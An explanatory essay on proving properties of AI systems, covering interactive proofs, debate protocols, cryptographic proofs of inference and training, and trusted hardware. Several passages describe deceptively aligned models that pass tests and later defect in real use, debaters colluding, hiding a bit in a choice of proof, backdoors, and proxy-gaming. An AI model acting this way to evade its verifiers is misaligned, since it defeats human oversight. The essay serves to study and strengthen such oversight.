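A wrong matrix of any size fails this check at least half the time. Suppose C has an error in row i and column j. In row i, the two sides differ by that error times the jth entry of r, plus terms that don't depend on the jth entry. Whatever those terms add up to, at most one of the entry's two possible values makes the difference zero. After k rounds with fresh vectors, a wrong matrix passes with probability at most 1/2^k, which is below one in a million for k = 20.

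Multiplying two n × n matrices in the usual way takes n³ multiplications, while each round of checking takes 3n². For n = 10,000, the product takes a trillion multiplications and 20 rounds of checking take 6 billion, or 0.6% as many. If the checker draws the entries of r at random from 0 to 999, a wrong matrix passes each round with probability at most one in 1,000, so two rounds are enough to reduce the probability to at most one in a million.

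Rūsiņš Freivalds devised this check in the 1970s. It works however much computing power the machine has, provided r is hidden from the machine until it returns C. A machine given r = (1, 0) in advance could put anything in the second column and still pass. *Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* (2014) mentions the Fiat–Shamir heuristic, a standard way to remove the exchange between prover and verifier. The prover computes the random challenge from its own answer with a scrambling function, and the guarantee then depends on computational hardness.

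### Answers that come with proofs

In an example from MIT's course, a patient gets a diagnosis from a model that is 99% accurate on benchmarks and wants to know whether this particular diagnosis is right. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes training models to prove each answer to a verifier. The paper appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025 as *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs*.

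The verifier is a program that people write for one task. It receives a question and a claimed answer, may ask the model further questions, and then accepts or rejects. It has soundness error s if it accepts any wrong answer to any question with probability at most s, whatever prover it faces. A model is β-self-proving if the verifier accepts its answer with probability at least β when the question is drawn at random from a given distribution. The model then answers questions from that distribution correctly with probability at least β − s.

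"Every prover" includes a model with unlimited computing power that has read the verifier's code and is trying to deceive. The model's motives affect only how often its answers pass. A deceptively aligned model could prove its answers throughout training and then stop, but the verifier would reject the unproven answers, and the operator would know not to use them.

Amit and colleagues tested the idea on greatest common divisors. The greatest common divisor of 252 and 198 is 18, and the proof is a pair of whole numbers, 4 and −5, for which 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18. The verifier checks that this equation holds and that 18 divides both numbers. Any common divisor of 252 and 198 also divides 4 × 252 − 5 × 198, so it can't be larger than 18. Wrong answers have no valid proof, so s is zero.

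The experiments used small language models with 6.3 million parameters, trained on pairs of numbers up to 10,000. In transcript learning, the model imitates transcripts, which are examples that contain an answer and a valid proof. Annotated transcript learning adds some intermediate steps of the calculation to each transcript. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback (RLVF), the model writes its own proofs, and training reinforces those that the verifier accepts. RLVF needs no example proofs, but the model must already succeed some of the time, so RLVF started from a model trained by transcript learning.

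| Training method | Correct answers | Correct answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript learning, then RLVF | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Annotated transcript learning | 98.6% | 96.0% |

With the last model, the verifier rejects 4% of answers, including 2.6% that are correct. RLVF took four million training steps, compared with 100,000 for the other two methods. Amit and colleagues also prove that transcript learning produces a self-proving model, but they assume that training has no misleading local optima, an assumption that doesn't hold for neural networks in general. Users don't have to rely on this theorem, because soundness depends only on the verifier.

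Developers now widely train large models with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a method related to RLVF. Training against a verifier doesn't guarantee anything about later answers unless the operator also runs the verifier on them. MIT's slides also list a 2025 variant that replaces the verifier with the language model itself, so it has no soundness guarantee.

Even a sound verifier leaves the model some choice in what it sends. The numbers 15 and −19 also prove that 18 is the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198, so a model could send one bit of hidden information by choosing between the two proofs. The verifier could prevent this by accepting only the smallest valid pair. But if the answer is a long program, very many versions may pass the same check, and some may do harm that the check doesn't cover.

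*Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to regulation, calling it proof-carrying output. A named authority publishes a rule as a precise yes-or-no test on signed inputs and the AI system's output. The system supplies a proof that its output passes, and independent software checks the proof. Before acting on the output, the user records a cryptographic commitment to the query, the rule, the output, the proof, the version of the checking software and the time. The commitment goes into a ledger that allows additions but no changes. The user reveals the proof only in an audit, and can't later deny or alter what the system produced.

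Avni and colleagues built working examples for tax calculations, self-driving cars and recommendation systems. In the tax example, a proof can show that the tax due follows from the declared figures under the published rule, but not that the figures are genuine or that the rule matches the law. Avni and colleagues treat both problems as out of scope, along with all free-form prose.

### Proofs about a whole model

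A buyer may instead want evidence about a model as a whole. Suppose a company sells the tax authority a rule that flags a return when deductions exceed 40% of income, and the rule is wrong on 10% of returns. The authority can estimate that error rate from its own audited returns, but it can't tell whether a better threshold exists. Shafi Goldwasser, Guy Rothblum, Jonathan Shafer and Amir Yehudayoff introduced PAC verification for this kind of question in 2021. The verifier, here the tax authority, must accept the model if it is nearly as accurate as the best one in its class and reject it otherwise, even when the company is dishonest.

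The company could prove its claim with two facts about a lower cut-off, say 5% of income. In this example, 10% of all returns are fraudulent with deductions below the cut-off, and 80% are honest with deductions above it. Any threshold of 5% or lower flags all those honest returns, so it is wrong at least 80% of the time. Any higher threshold misses all those frauds, so it is wrong at least 10% of the time. Therefore, no threshold can do better than the company's rule.

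The authority only has to estimate the rule's error rate and the share of returns in each of the two groups. About 24,000 audited returns are enough to estimate all three to within one percentage point at 95% confidence. For a single threshold, the authority could find the best one itself from a similar number of returns. For classes with many adjustable parts, verifying can take far fewer samples than learning. Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff found one class for which this is true, and another for which verification takes almost as many samples as learning.

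PAC verification doesn't depend on how the company trained the model. According to MIT's course, a proof of correct training would be a different kind of evidence, since following the prescribed procedure doesn't guarantee that a model is accurate, robust or fair. But PAC verification covers only average accuracy, as PAC learning does, so it can miss a backdoor with rare triggers.

### Why a second prover helps

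Many important questions have no formal verifier, because their answers depend on human judgement. A person might be able to judge each clause of a thousand-page contract but not have time to read it all. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AI models debate the answer in front of a human judge, who would then need to settle only a small point.

Suppose a calculation has about a million steps. Debater A claims that the result is "yes" and states what the computer's memory contained halfway through. Debater B says which half contains an error, A states the memory contents in the middle of that half, and they continue halving in this way. After 20 rounds, one step remains for the judge to check. If A's answer is false, at least one half contains an error at every stage, and an honest B with enough computing power can always find such a half.

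Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that debates of this kind can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE, which are those a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the length of the question, even if it needs exponential time. The theorem assumes that the judge runs in polynomial time and that both debaters have unlimited computing power.

In 1992, Adi Shamir proved that a single prover can also convince a polynomial-time verifier of any true answer to a PSPACE problem. But *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains that Shamir's theorem requires a precise mathematical description of every step. It fails in general if some steps consult an oracle, a source of answers whose inner workings nobody can see, such as a human judge. The debate theorem still holds with an oracle, because the judge can answer the last question. Complexity theorists say that such a result relativizes.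 According to Chen and colleagues, UK AISI's alignment team considers this property essential for any interactive proof meant to help with AI safety.

Adding a second debater introduces an assumption that the matrix check doesn't need. The theorem covers every strategy a dishonest debater could use, but only if the other plays honestly. If both models act to make the same false answer win, B can stay silent and the judge never sees the error. Developers hope to prevent this by rewarding each debater only for beating the other, but the guarantee then depends on how the debaters respond to that reward.

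### Arguments that nobody can refute

Real models have limited computing power, which a dishonest debater can exploit. Let N be a 600-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A fast test tells both debaters that N is not prime but doesn't reveal a factor. The dishonest debater claims that N is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges, and claims that no range contains a factor.

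The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which. Whichever range it chooses, its dishonest opponent divides that range into ten smaller ones. After about 300 rounds, the question is whether one particular number divides N. It almost certainly doesn't, so the dishonest debater wins. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. Beth Barnes described the problem in 2020, after it came up in debate experiments.

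*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by having debater A write out every step of the argument. Debater B then points to one supposed mistake, and the judge examines only that step. For a calculation of T steps, the honest debater needs on the order of T log T steps, while the number of questions for the judge stays constant regardless of T. The honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge can also question separate copies of each debater that can't see one another's replies, which makes it harder to keep up a false story.

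Another theorem allows for people who don't always give the same answer. In one of the paper's examples, a debater reviews studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, and predicts that 75% of people would call a certain study flawed. If its opponent objects, a sample of people judge the study, and the debater loses if the share who call it flawed is too far from 75%. Small errors in these predictions could add up over a long argument, so the theorem assumes that if no human answer's probability changes by more than x, the probability of the final result changes by at most Kx. The number of human answers needed is proportional to K².

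This number doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but it can be very large. Even for K = 1, the protocol as written requires about 20 million human answers to settle one disputed step. A version that the researchers checked with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, uses different constants. K can be as large as T, the number of steps in the argument, and the method saves human effort only if K is well below √T.

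The method is limited to arguments that people could check in full if they had the time. It doesn't help a debater that can solve a problem but can't write out such an argument.

### Asking for probabilities instead of mistakes

A later protocol keeps the short debate and changes what the second model has to do. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, call the two models the prover and the estimator. The estimator doesn't need to find a mistake, only to give reasonable probabilities:

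1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the correct answer is "yes".
2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and divides the claim into q subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for which of them are true.
4. The new probabilities imply a probability for the main claim. If this differs from the earlier one in the direction the prover predicted, the prover gains in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses.
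5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the two models repeat the process for it. In the last round, human judgement replaces the new probabilities.

Whatever the prover gains, the estimator loses. In the example with the number N, the estimator can answer that N is not prime and assign each of the ten subclaims an equal chance of being the false one, so each has a 90% chance of being true. To win much, the prover would have to find a subclaim for which 90% is badly wrong, but it hasn't located the factor either. If it picks a true subclaim, the estimate is off by ten percentage points, and if it does the same in the next round, by only one.

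The theorem guarantees soundness and completeness. Soundness means that for every prover strategy, there is an estimator, not much larger than the prover, that keeps the prover's average reward at or below 1/ρ^(d+1) times the fraction of questions the prover answers correctly, plus a small error η. Here d is the number of rounds and ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to small errors. Completeness means that an honest prover earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any estimator, if it can answer every subclaim and its argument is ρ-stable.

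An argument is ρ-stable if changing the probability of each subclaim by at most x changes the probability of the conclusion by at most ρx. For example, suppose the conclusion is that most studies of a drug find it effective, and two thirds of them do. The conclusion fails only if at least a quarter of the favourable studies are wrong. If a random quarter are wrong, the probability of each favourable result falls by 0.25 and the probability of the conclusion falls from 1 to 0, so ρ is 4.

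A mathematical proof with ten necessary steps is less stable. If exactly one step, chosen at random, is false, each step has only a 10% chance of being false, but the proof certainly fails, so ρ is 10. When a correct proof has many steps, a dishonest estimator can cast enough doubt on it to defeat it by giving each step a small chance of being false. An honest prover that has only unstable arguments will therefore lose on average, even if both models have the right answer. The protocol rejects good arguments in these cases, but it still doesn't accept bad ones, because soundness doesn't require stability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that provers could support mathematical subclaims with computer-checkable proofs and use debate for the rest.

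An earlier version of the paper defined stability using conditional probabilities, which made the main theorem wrong. Three researchers found and fixed the error and became co-authors. The current version is from July 2026.

The bound on the estimator's size is also large. It is proportional to 2^(3q)/η², and η must be much smaller than 1/ρ^(d+1) for the rewards to favour honesty. The estimator's size therefore grows roughly as ρ^(2d), while a full argument has q^d steps, so the theorem guarantees a saving in computation only if ρ² is below q. Even then, with q = 16 and ρ = 2, the factor 2^(3q) is so large that the guarantee applies only to arguments of more than 10^31 steps. A trained estimator might need far less computation than the proof allows for.

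### From equilibrium to trained models

A second theorem in the same paper concerns a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the prover commits to a strategy, the estimator gives its best response, and the prover can't do noticeably better by committing to a different strategy. In every such equilibrium, the prover answers more than 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly. The theorem assumes that the prover has a strategy that can answer all the subclaims with probability at least 1 − ε/ρ^(d+1), and that its arguments are ρ-stable with at least the same probability. With ρ = 4, d = 5 rounds and ε = 1%, each condition may fail on only about one question in 410,000, and the theorem guarantees more than 95% correct answers.

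Training may not reach such an equilibrium. The proof shows that a good estimator exists by constructing it step by step, but each step uses the correct answers, which would take exponential time to find, so the proof doesn't show that training can find such an estimator. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend giving the estimator several training updates for each one the prover receives, so that it stays close to its best response. They also suggest using the prover's average reward to judge whether training has succeeded. This test is reliable only if the estimator is strong, because a prover can also earn high rewards by giving false answers to an estimator that overestimates how likely they are to be correct.

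An equilibrium describes how the models play the training game on questions from the training distribution. A deceptively aligned prover could play the equilibrium strategy in training and do something else when it recognises that it is in real use. The 2023 paper proposes that the debate continue in use without human judges, and that the operator trust the first model's answer unless the second objects. This helps if the second model is still honest, but the equilibrium theorem does not guarantee that either model will behave in use as it did in training. The theorem also allows up to 5% of answers to be wrong in the example above, and does not limit how harmful those answers could be.

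The 2025 paper cites experiments from 2023 and 2024, most of which used language models as both debaters and judges. Brown-Cohen and colleagues see some positive signs in these experiments that debate led to more accurate judgements on standard sets of questions. Their own paper recommends experiments but reports none, so the evidence for prover-estimator debate is still purely theoretical.

### Returning to a single prover

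Chen and colleagues ask whether a proof can include human judgement without a second debater. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that this is impossible in general, because no efficient single-prover system works for every computation that consults an oracle (here, the human judge). For example, if the result depends on each of a million unrelated human answers, the verifier has to check them all.

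The problem becomes manageable if the result is robust, meaning it stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the human answers change. The prover lists questions with the answers people would give, proves that its conclusion follows from the list, and lets the verifier check a random sample of the answers. If the conclusion is false, more than a fraction ε of the listed answers must be wrong. With ε at 5%, a random sample of 90 answers has less than a 1% chance of missing every error, however long the list is.

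The prover must also prove that it listed the right questions. This is harder when later questions depend on earlier answers, because the prover could adjust parts of the list after learning what the verifier will check. Chen and colleagues prevent this by requiring the prover to send checksums (short summaries of the list) at the start. Two of their protocols are sound against provers with unlimited computing power. Another needs only a constant number of rounds and less work from the verifier, but is sound only against provers limited to feasible computation.

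The last protocol requires no assumptions about the result, but the oracle's answers must follow a low-degree polynomial, the same structure that makes it possible to repair tampered models. The verifier then needs only one query to the oracle. Any database can be extended to such a polynomial, but there is no known way to express human judgement as one.

Robustness suits the drug example, in which a few misjudged studies don't change the majority, better than it suits contracts. The 2023 debate paper uses a contract as its main example of work that a model could do but people would struggle to check, and notes that misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. If one comma can change the outcome, a random sample of clauses will usually miss it. Chen and colleagues suggest making results more robust by rephrasing questions or asking several people, but this can't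 catch a flaw in a clause that nobody examined. It helps only with mistakes in judging a clause.

### When the verifier makes mistakes

When a question has no formal verifier, one option is to train a verifier. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) studies learned verifiers as an alternative to hand-designed proof systems. Learned verifiers greatly widen the range of questions that can be checked, but they are neural networks, and a prover may find false arguments that they accept. Without a proof that covers every prover, the operator again has to trust tests.

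Human judges have the same weakness. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that classical theory treats the verifier as a program that carries out every check exactly, and instead considers a person who reviews a fixed model's answer and may make mistakes. It also distinguishes a limit on how often the person accepts a false answer, whatever the prover does, from a limit on the average error over a set of tasks. Only the first kind protects against a model that looks for the person's weak points.

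Asking more people averages out random mistakes, but not mistakes that most people share. Suppose human judges reliably give the wrong answer to 1% of questions. An argument with 1,000 independent steps would then almost certainly contain at least one such question, and a dishonest debater that knew which one could direct the debate there. The 2023 paper leaves open whether debate can work when the judge is wrong on some subset of questions. The 2025 paper still lists systematic human error as an unsolved problem, along with the possibility that debaters hide information in their subclaims.

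## Can one prove which model ran and how it was trained?

Most questions people ask a language model have no formal verifier, so they can't get a proof that the answer is right. They may still be able to get a proof that a particular model produced it. Suppose a bank tests a model before approving it for loan decisions, then buys access to it over the internet. The supplier could send some requests to a cheaper model, or an intruder on the server could change the replies. The bank receives only text, and Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) points out that the text alone is not a reliable way to tell whether the approved model produced it.

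### Committing to the weights

The supplier first has to specify which model it means. It can do this by publishing a cryptographic hash of the model's weights. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, typically of 32 bytes. If nobody can feasibly find two files with the same string, the published string is a commitment, meaning that the supplier can't later pass off other weights as the same model.

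A Merkle tree lets the supplier reveal one part of the weights without sending the rest. The supplier divides the weights into, say, eight blocks and hashes each one. It hashes the eight results in pairs to get four, hashes those in pairs to get two, and hashes the last two to get a single string, the root, which it publishes. To show what the third block contains, it sends the block and three hashes: one for the fourth block, one for the first two blocks and one for the last four. Anyone can use these to recompute the root and compare it with the published one. For a billion blocks, about 30 hashes are enough.

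The root commits the supplier to some set of weights, but it doesn't show that these are the weights the bank tested. If the weights are public, anyone can recompute the root from them. If they are secret, the bank can demand proofs during its tests and check that later proofs refer to the same root.

### Proving a long calculation

Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes a system of this kind, which works as follows:

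1. The supplier publishes the commitment.
2. The client sends a prompt and a random number. The number helps to determine the model's random choices, so the supplier can't choose them.
3. The supplier runs the model and returns the answer.
4. The supplier constructs a proof that the committed weights, given that prompt and those random choices, produce exactly that answer.
5. The client checks the proof against the commitment, without needing the weights.

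The proof should be succinct, meaning that checking it is much faster than repeating the calculation. Many succinct proof systems rely on the sumcheck protocol, which checks a long sum in a few rounds. Suppose the supplier claims that the numbers 1, 3, 2 and 7 add up to 13. These are the values of g(x, y) = 1 + 2x + y + 3xy when x and y are each 0 or 1. All calculations are modulo 101.

1. The supplier sends the line 7x + 3 as its claim about g(x, 0) + g(x, 1). The client checks that the line's values at 0 and 1, which are 3 and 10, add up to 13.
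2. The client picks a random x, say 5. The line's value there is 38, so the supplier must now show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 38.
3. The supplier sends the line 16y + 11 as its claim about g(5, y). Its values at 0 and 1 are 11 and 27, which add up to 38.
4. The client picks a random y, say 3, where the line's value is 59. It calculates g(5, 3) itself and also gets 59.

If the supplier claimed a total of 14, it would have to send an incorrect line in the first step, because the correct line gives 13. Two different lines meet in at most one point, so for at least 100 of the 101 possible choices of x, the supplier would have to defend another false claim. Its chance of passing both rounds is at most 2/101. A sum of a billion terms takes 30 rounds, and Sable draws its random values from a set of about 2^124 numbers, so the chance of escaping detection is negligible.

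Each number in a matrix product is a sum, so this protocol covers most of a neural network's computation. The client can't do the last step itself because it doesn't have the weights, so the supplier provides the value and proves that it agrees with the commitment. The protocol reduces a claim about one layer's output to a claim about the previous layer's output, and so on back to the prompt, which the client knows. For steps that aren't sums, such as rounding, the supplier proves that each input-output pair appears in a public table.

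The supplier can create the proof without exchanging messages with the client by using the Fiat–Shamir heuristic, which generates the client's random choices with a hash function. If the hash function behaves like a random one, a supplier that evaluates it Q times can prove a false statement in Sable with probability at most about Q/2^103. For 2^60 evaluations, this bound is about one in nine trillion.

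### Keeping the weights secret

An ordinary proof may reveal something about the weights. Each Sable proof reveals a small part of the encoded weights, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal all of them. He therefore intends the current version for models whose weights are already public.

A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing except that the claim is true. To show that a proof system has this property, cryptographers describe a simulator that doesn't know the weights but produces imitations that no feasible computation can distinguish from real proofs. Anything someone could learn from a real proof, they could therefore also learn from an imitation made without the weights. A supplier can't use the simulator to cheat, because the simulator chooses the random challenges in advance, which a real supplier can't do.

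### What proofs cost in 2026

Until recently, such proofs were impractical for large models. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that took about 2,646 seconds to prove a single token from Llama-2-7B. Proofs can be slow on ordinary processors even for small models. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), proving a 16-token run of GPT-2 Large, which has fewer than a billion parameters, took about 526 seconds on 32 processor threads.

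Two systems from November 2026 are much faster: Sable, by Solberg, and FlashProve, a research prototype from Anthropic and academic collaborators. The figures for FlashProve come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) and from Solberg's comparison of the two systems.

| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them used for each token |
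| Length of text | 4,096 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Proving time on one GPU | 92.5 seconds | About 9 seconds per request, in batches of 24 |
| GPU time compared with running the model | 50 times | 72 to 94 times |
| Size of proof | 141 MB | 19 MB |
| Time to check on one processor core or thread | 19 seconds | 21 seconds |
| Zero-knowledge | No | Yes |

The two overheads aren't directly comparable, because the teams measured them against different software for running the model. Solberg puts the cost of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents. At that price, a service that answers a hundred million requests of that length a day would spend $6.4 million on each day's proofs.

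Sable and FlashProve also require the supplier to serve a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. Companies normally run models with floating-point arithmetic, in which the result can depend on the order of additions and therefore on the hardware and software. A single difference in rounding may change a word of the output and everything after it.

The whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B has the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. It answers 81.8% of the questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, correctly, compared with 83.2% for the original. The proof covers only the whole-number version, so the bank should run its tests on that version too. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies generated with ordinary arithmetic matched the first choice of FlashProve's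 whole-number model at every token.

A client also needs to know which part of a reply a proof covers. A Sable proof covers every generated token, the random choices among possible tokens, and the rule for when to stop. According to Solberg, FlashProve proves one token by default, and an optional setting checks a whole reply against a looser standard than requiring each token to be the model's first choice.

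Proving that a protocol is secure does not show that the program the client relies on implements it correctly. The FlashProve team used Lean to prove that its protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge, and that a slow reference verifier accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers. The team did not prove this for the fast verifier, though it gave the same result as the slow one on every test. Help Net Security notes that someone still has to read the formal statements and check that they mean what the paper claims.

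### Checking a sample of the steps

The supplier can instead record the calculation and let the client check a few steps at random, which takes less computation. The supplier must commit to the full record before it learns which steps the client will check. If 1% of the steps are false, 300 independent checks find at least one with probability 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. If only one step in a million is false, the same number of checks finds one with probability of about 0.03%.

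One false step may be enough to change an answer, and checking a random sample of the steps could miss it. Succinct proofs therefore encode the calculation in a way that makes errors easy to detect. In the sumcheck protocol, one wrong number produces a line that is wrong almost everywhere, so checking a single random point nearly always reveals the error. Much of the extra computation goes into this encoding.

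*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol that avoids most of that overhead by giving a weaker guarantee. The supplier commits to the activations of every neuron with a Merkle tree. The client picks a random neuron in the output layer and asks for its activation and those of all the neurons that feed into it. The client then uses the committed weights to check that the output neuron's activation follows from the others. It picks one of the neurons from the layer below at random and repeats the check, layer by layer, until it reaches the input.

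Checking unrelated neurons works less well. Anchuri and colleagues found that when two models give different answers, their activations usually differ only in the later layers, so a check in an early layer would probably pass. A path from output to input includes every layer and ends at data the client already has.

Anchuri and colleagues report that this cuts the time to produce a proof from minutes to milliseconds, although the proofs are somewhat larger. For comparison, they cite about 15 minutes for zkLLM, a full proof system from 2024, on models with up to 13 billion parameters. They tested their method on Llama-2-7B and on ResNet-18, a small image classifier. Both had the statistical properties the method needs, and in their tests the check always distinguished models with very different behaviour.

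The guarantee, called "other-model soundness", means that the client can detect a supplier that ran a different model whose behaviour differs substantially from that of the intended one. The theory doesn't cover a supplier that invents a record by means other than running a different model. Several attempts to forge a record this way failed in experiments, but that doesn't prove that every attempt would fail. The guarantee also offers little protection against a copy of the approved model with a backdoor, because such a copy behaves almost exactly like the original. The method isn't zero-knowledge, because the supplier reveals activations and weights.

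A client who has the weights can instead repeat part of the work. *TOPLOC* stores a 258-byte fingerprint of the model's activations for every 32 tokens, and the client checks this fingerprint against its own calculation. In the paper's experiments, the check detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms. *DiFR* offers a similar check that tolerates the small differences between machines.

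Sampling can also reduce the cost of full proofs. Suppose a supplier answers a million requests and the bank then chooses 300 of them at random for proof. At Sable's prices, proving them costs about $19 and adds about 1.5% to the computing time. If the supplier used a cheaper model for 1% of the requests, the bank has a 95% chance of finding out.

Checking a sample of replies may be enough to deter a company that wants to save money. When the chance of detection is 0.03%, a penalty deters cheating only if it is more than about 3,300 times the expected gain. Sampling does not protect against a single altered reply that can do irreversible harm, because that reply will probably not be in the sample and detection would come too late anyway.

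### Proving how a model was trained

Training is also a calculation, so in principle a company can prove that it followed a stated procedure. Suppose a model predicts an output by multiplying the input by a single weight, 2. For an input of 3, it predicts 6, but the correct output is 9. With a common training rule and a step size of 0.1, the weight increases by 0.1 × 3 × (9 − 6) = 0.9, to 2.9. Anyone who has the old weight, the example and the rule can confirm the new weight. If the company had also trained on an undeclared example, the new weight would normally be different.

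In 2023, Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed applying this idea to large models under the name "proof of training data". The company hands over its data, its code and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The verifier reruns the training between some of the checkpoints and compares the results. They also suggested a way to fix the random seed before training. This matters because someone who controls the training randomness can plant a backdoor in some kinds of model without departing from the prescribed algorithm. Finally, they suggested a test of whether a model had recently seen a particular example, based on models' tendency to fit data unusually well for a while after training on it.

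Suppose a training run has 10,000 stretches and 100 of them include undeclared training. A spot check that repeats 300 random stretches has about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 100. If only one stretch in the run includes undeclared training, the chance of finding it is 3%. The check repeats 3% of the whole run, which is expensive for a large model. The verifier also has to see the data and the weights.

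A zero-knowledge proof of training lets a company prove how it trained a model without revealing the training data or the model itself. *ZKBoost* (2026) defines such proofs for one family of decision-tree models. The definition requires that an honest company can always produce a valid proof, that any company producing one must have a dataset from which the stated algorithm yields the committed model, and that the proof reveals nothing else about the dataset or the model. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that most early work covered simple models such as logistic regression and decision trees. Later systems extended the method to neural networks. One of these, ZkAudit, also lets an auditor ask further questions about the committed data and receive answers with proofs that they are correct, according to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*.

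No published system proves how the largest models were trained. If proving a training step took 50 times as long as performing it, as proving inference does in Sable, the proof of a 60-day run would occupy the same chips for about eight years. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports much shorter proof times, from 15.7 seconds for a model with 125 million parameters to 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion. But it proves only that the committed weights reach a stated objective on public text, which is evidence about the finished model and doesn't verify every step of its training.

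Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang point out that laws that single out models by how much computation their training used still depend on companies' own reports. They propose a system for the largest training runs in which the developer commits to a specification and records of the run, and the verifier also observes the network traffic between machines.

Even a complete proof of training shows only how the model was produced from the dataset the company committed to. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) explicitly excludes companies that choose or forge this dataset. A supplier could prove that its loan model was trained on a particular file of 100,000 records, but the bank would need other evidence that the records describe real loans.

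### The part that trusted hardware plays

A trusted execution environment can certify which program ran with almost none of the overhead of a cryptographic proof, but the client has to trust the chip. The client may also wrongly assume that the certificate covers the model's weights. Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs models in such environments, explains that the hardware measures the program at launch, before the weights arrive. Tinfoil therefore publishes a separate commitment to the weights, and the client checks that the server uses the committed weights.

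Regulators can use the same hardware to examine a model that its developer wants to keep secret. Harack's main example, in *AI Verification* (2026), is a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, UK AISI and Anthropic. The participants inspected a program together, then ran it on private data from more than one of them without anyone having to reveal their data to the others. Harack thinks this approach could already work at scale for commercial models, since recent Nvidia chips support it. He doubts that current versions would hold up if a state such as the United States or China were determined to defeat them.

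Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes a design for agreements between such states in which neither side has to trust the other's chips. Simple devices on a data centre's network cables record what passes through and give the other side only hashes. Later, the other side picks records at random, and the operator enters the originals into an isolated facility that repeats the calculations and releases only an agreed result. Guards and inspectors protect the equipment. Cankaya would replace the repeated calculations with zero-knowledge proofs if these become practical.

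He wants verification to add less than 10% to the cost of the monitored hardware, ideally less than 1%. At an overhead of 50 times, a 1% budget would cover proofs of one request in 5,000. A mismatch may also come from a hardware fault or a software error rather than cheating, so the parties would need to measure how often such faults occur and agree in advance on how to investigate them.

### Integrity is not good behaviour

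All these methods establish integrity, which means that a stated calculation was run on stated data, but they do not show that the result is safe.

| Threat | What can remove it |
|---|---|
| The supplier uses a different or altered model | A proof of inference |
| An intruder changes the reply after the model produces it | A proof of inference |
| The supplier cuts the reply short | A proof of inference that covers the stopping rule |
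| The company adds undeclared data or training steps | A proof of the whole training run |
| The declared data contains examples that plant a backdoor | Neither |
| Training on the declared data produces a deceptive model | Neither |

Suppose the bank's model is deceptively aligned. The supplier trains it as promised, commits to its weights and uses those weights for every answer. The model behaves well in the bank's tests, and each answer comes with a valid proof. Later it recognises that it is in real use and approves a fraudulent loan. That answer also comes with a valid proof, because the committed weights produced it.

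An AI agent acts on text from web pages and other programs. A proof can show that the model responded to that text correctly, but Solberg notes that the client needs separate evidence of where the text came from.

Integrity still matters for other guarantees. Consensus sampling returns an answer only if enough of several models would plausibly have given it. This requires the true probabilities from each model, which a supplier could prove with a method like those above. A robustness certificate calculated from a model's weights protects users only if the supplier serves those weights. If an approved model causes harm, a proof lets investigators establish which weights and input produced the answer. They can then rerun the calculation and study it without relying on the supplier's account.

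## Can "safe" be stated precisely enough to prove, for models of today's size?

A proof of inference works because the claim "these weights produced this answer" has an exact mathematical meaning, which "this answer does no harm" lacks. In Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes*, Shafi Goldwasser says she found alignment defined as agreement with human values, but objects that these values "seem to be a moving target". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson points out in *Theory and AI Alignment* that the theorems on interactive proofs need a mathematical version of the claim to be checked. He suspects that finding one for "this AI will be nice" is about 90% of the problem.

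*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) considers a chatbot that should never give harmful advice. If "harmful" refers to what happens afterwards, the definition needs a very detailed model of the world, because the same advice can help one person and injure another. The rule could instead forbid advice the chatbot believes to be harmful, but checking this requires a reliable way to read beliefs from a neural network. Under either rule, people will disagree about borderline cases.

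A developer could replace harm with something measurable, such as the number of users who report an injury. Fewer reports normally mean fewer injuries, but a system that searches hard for ways to reduce the number may discourage people from reporting. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a specification may need to be highly accurate, especially for a system that is good at planning.

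### What theorems guarantee in place of safety

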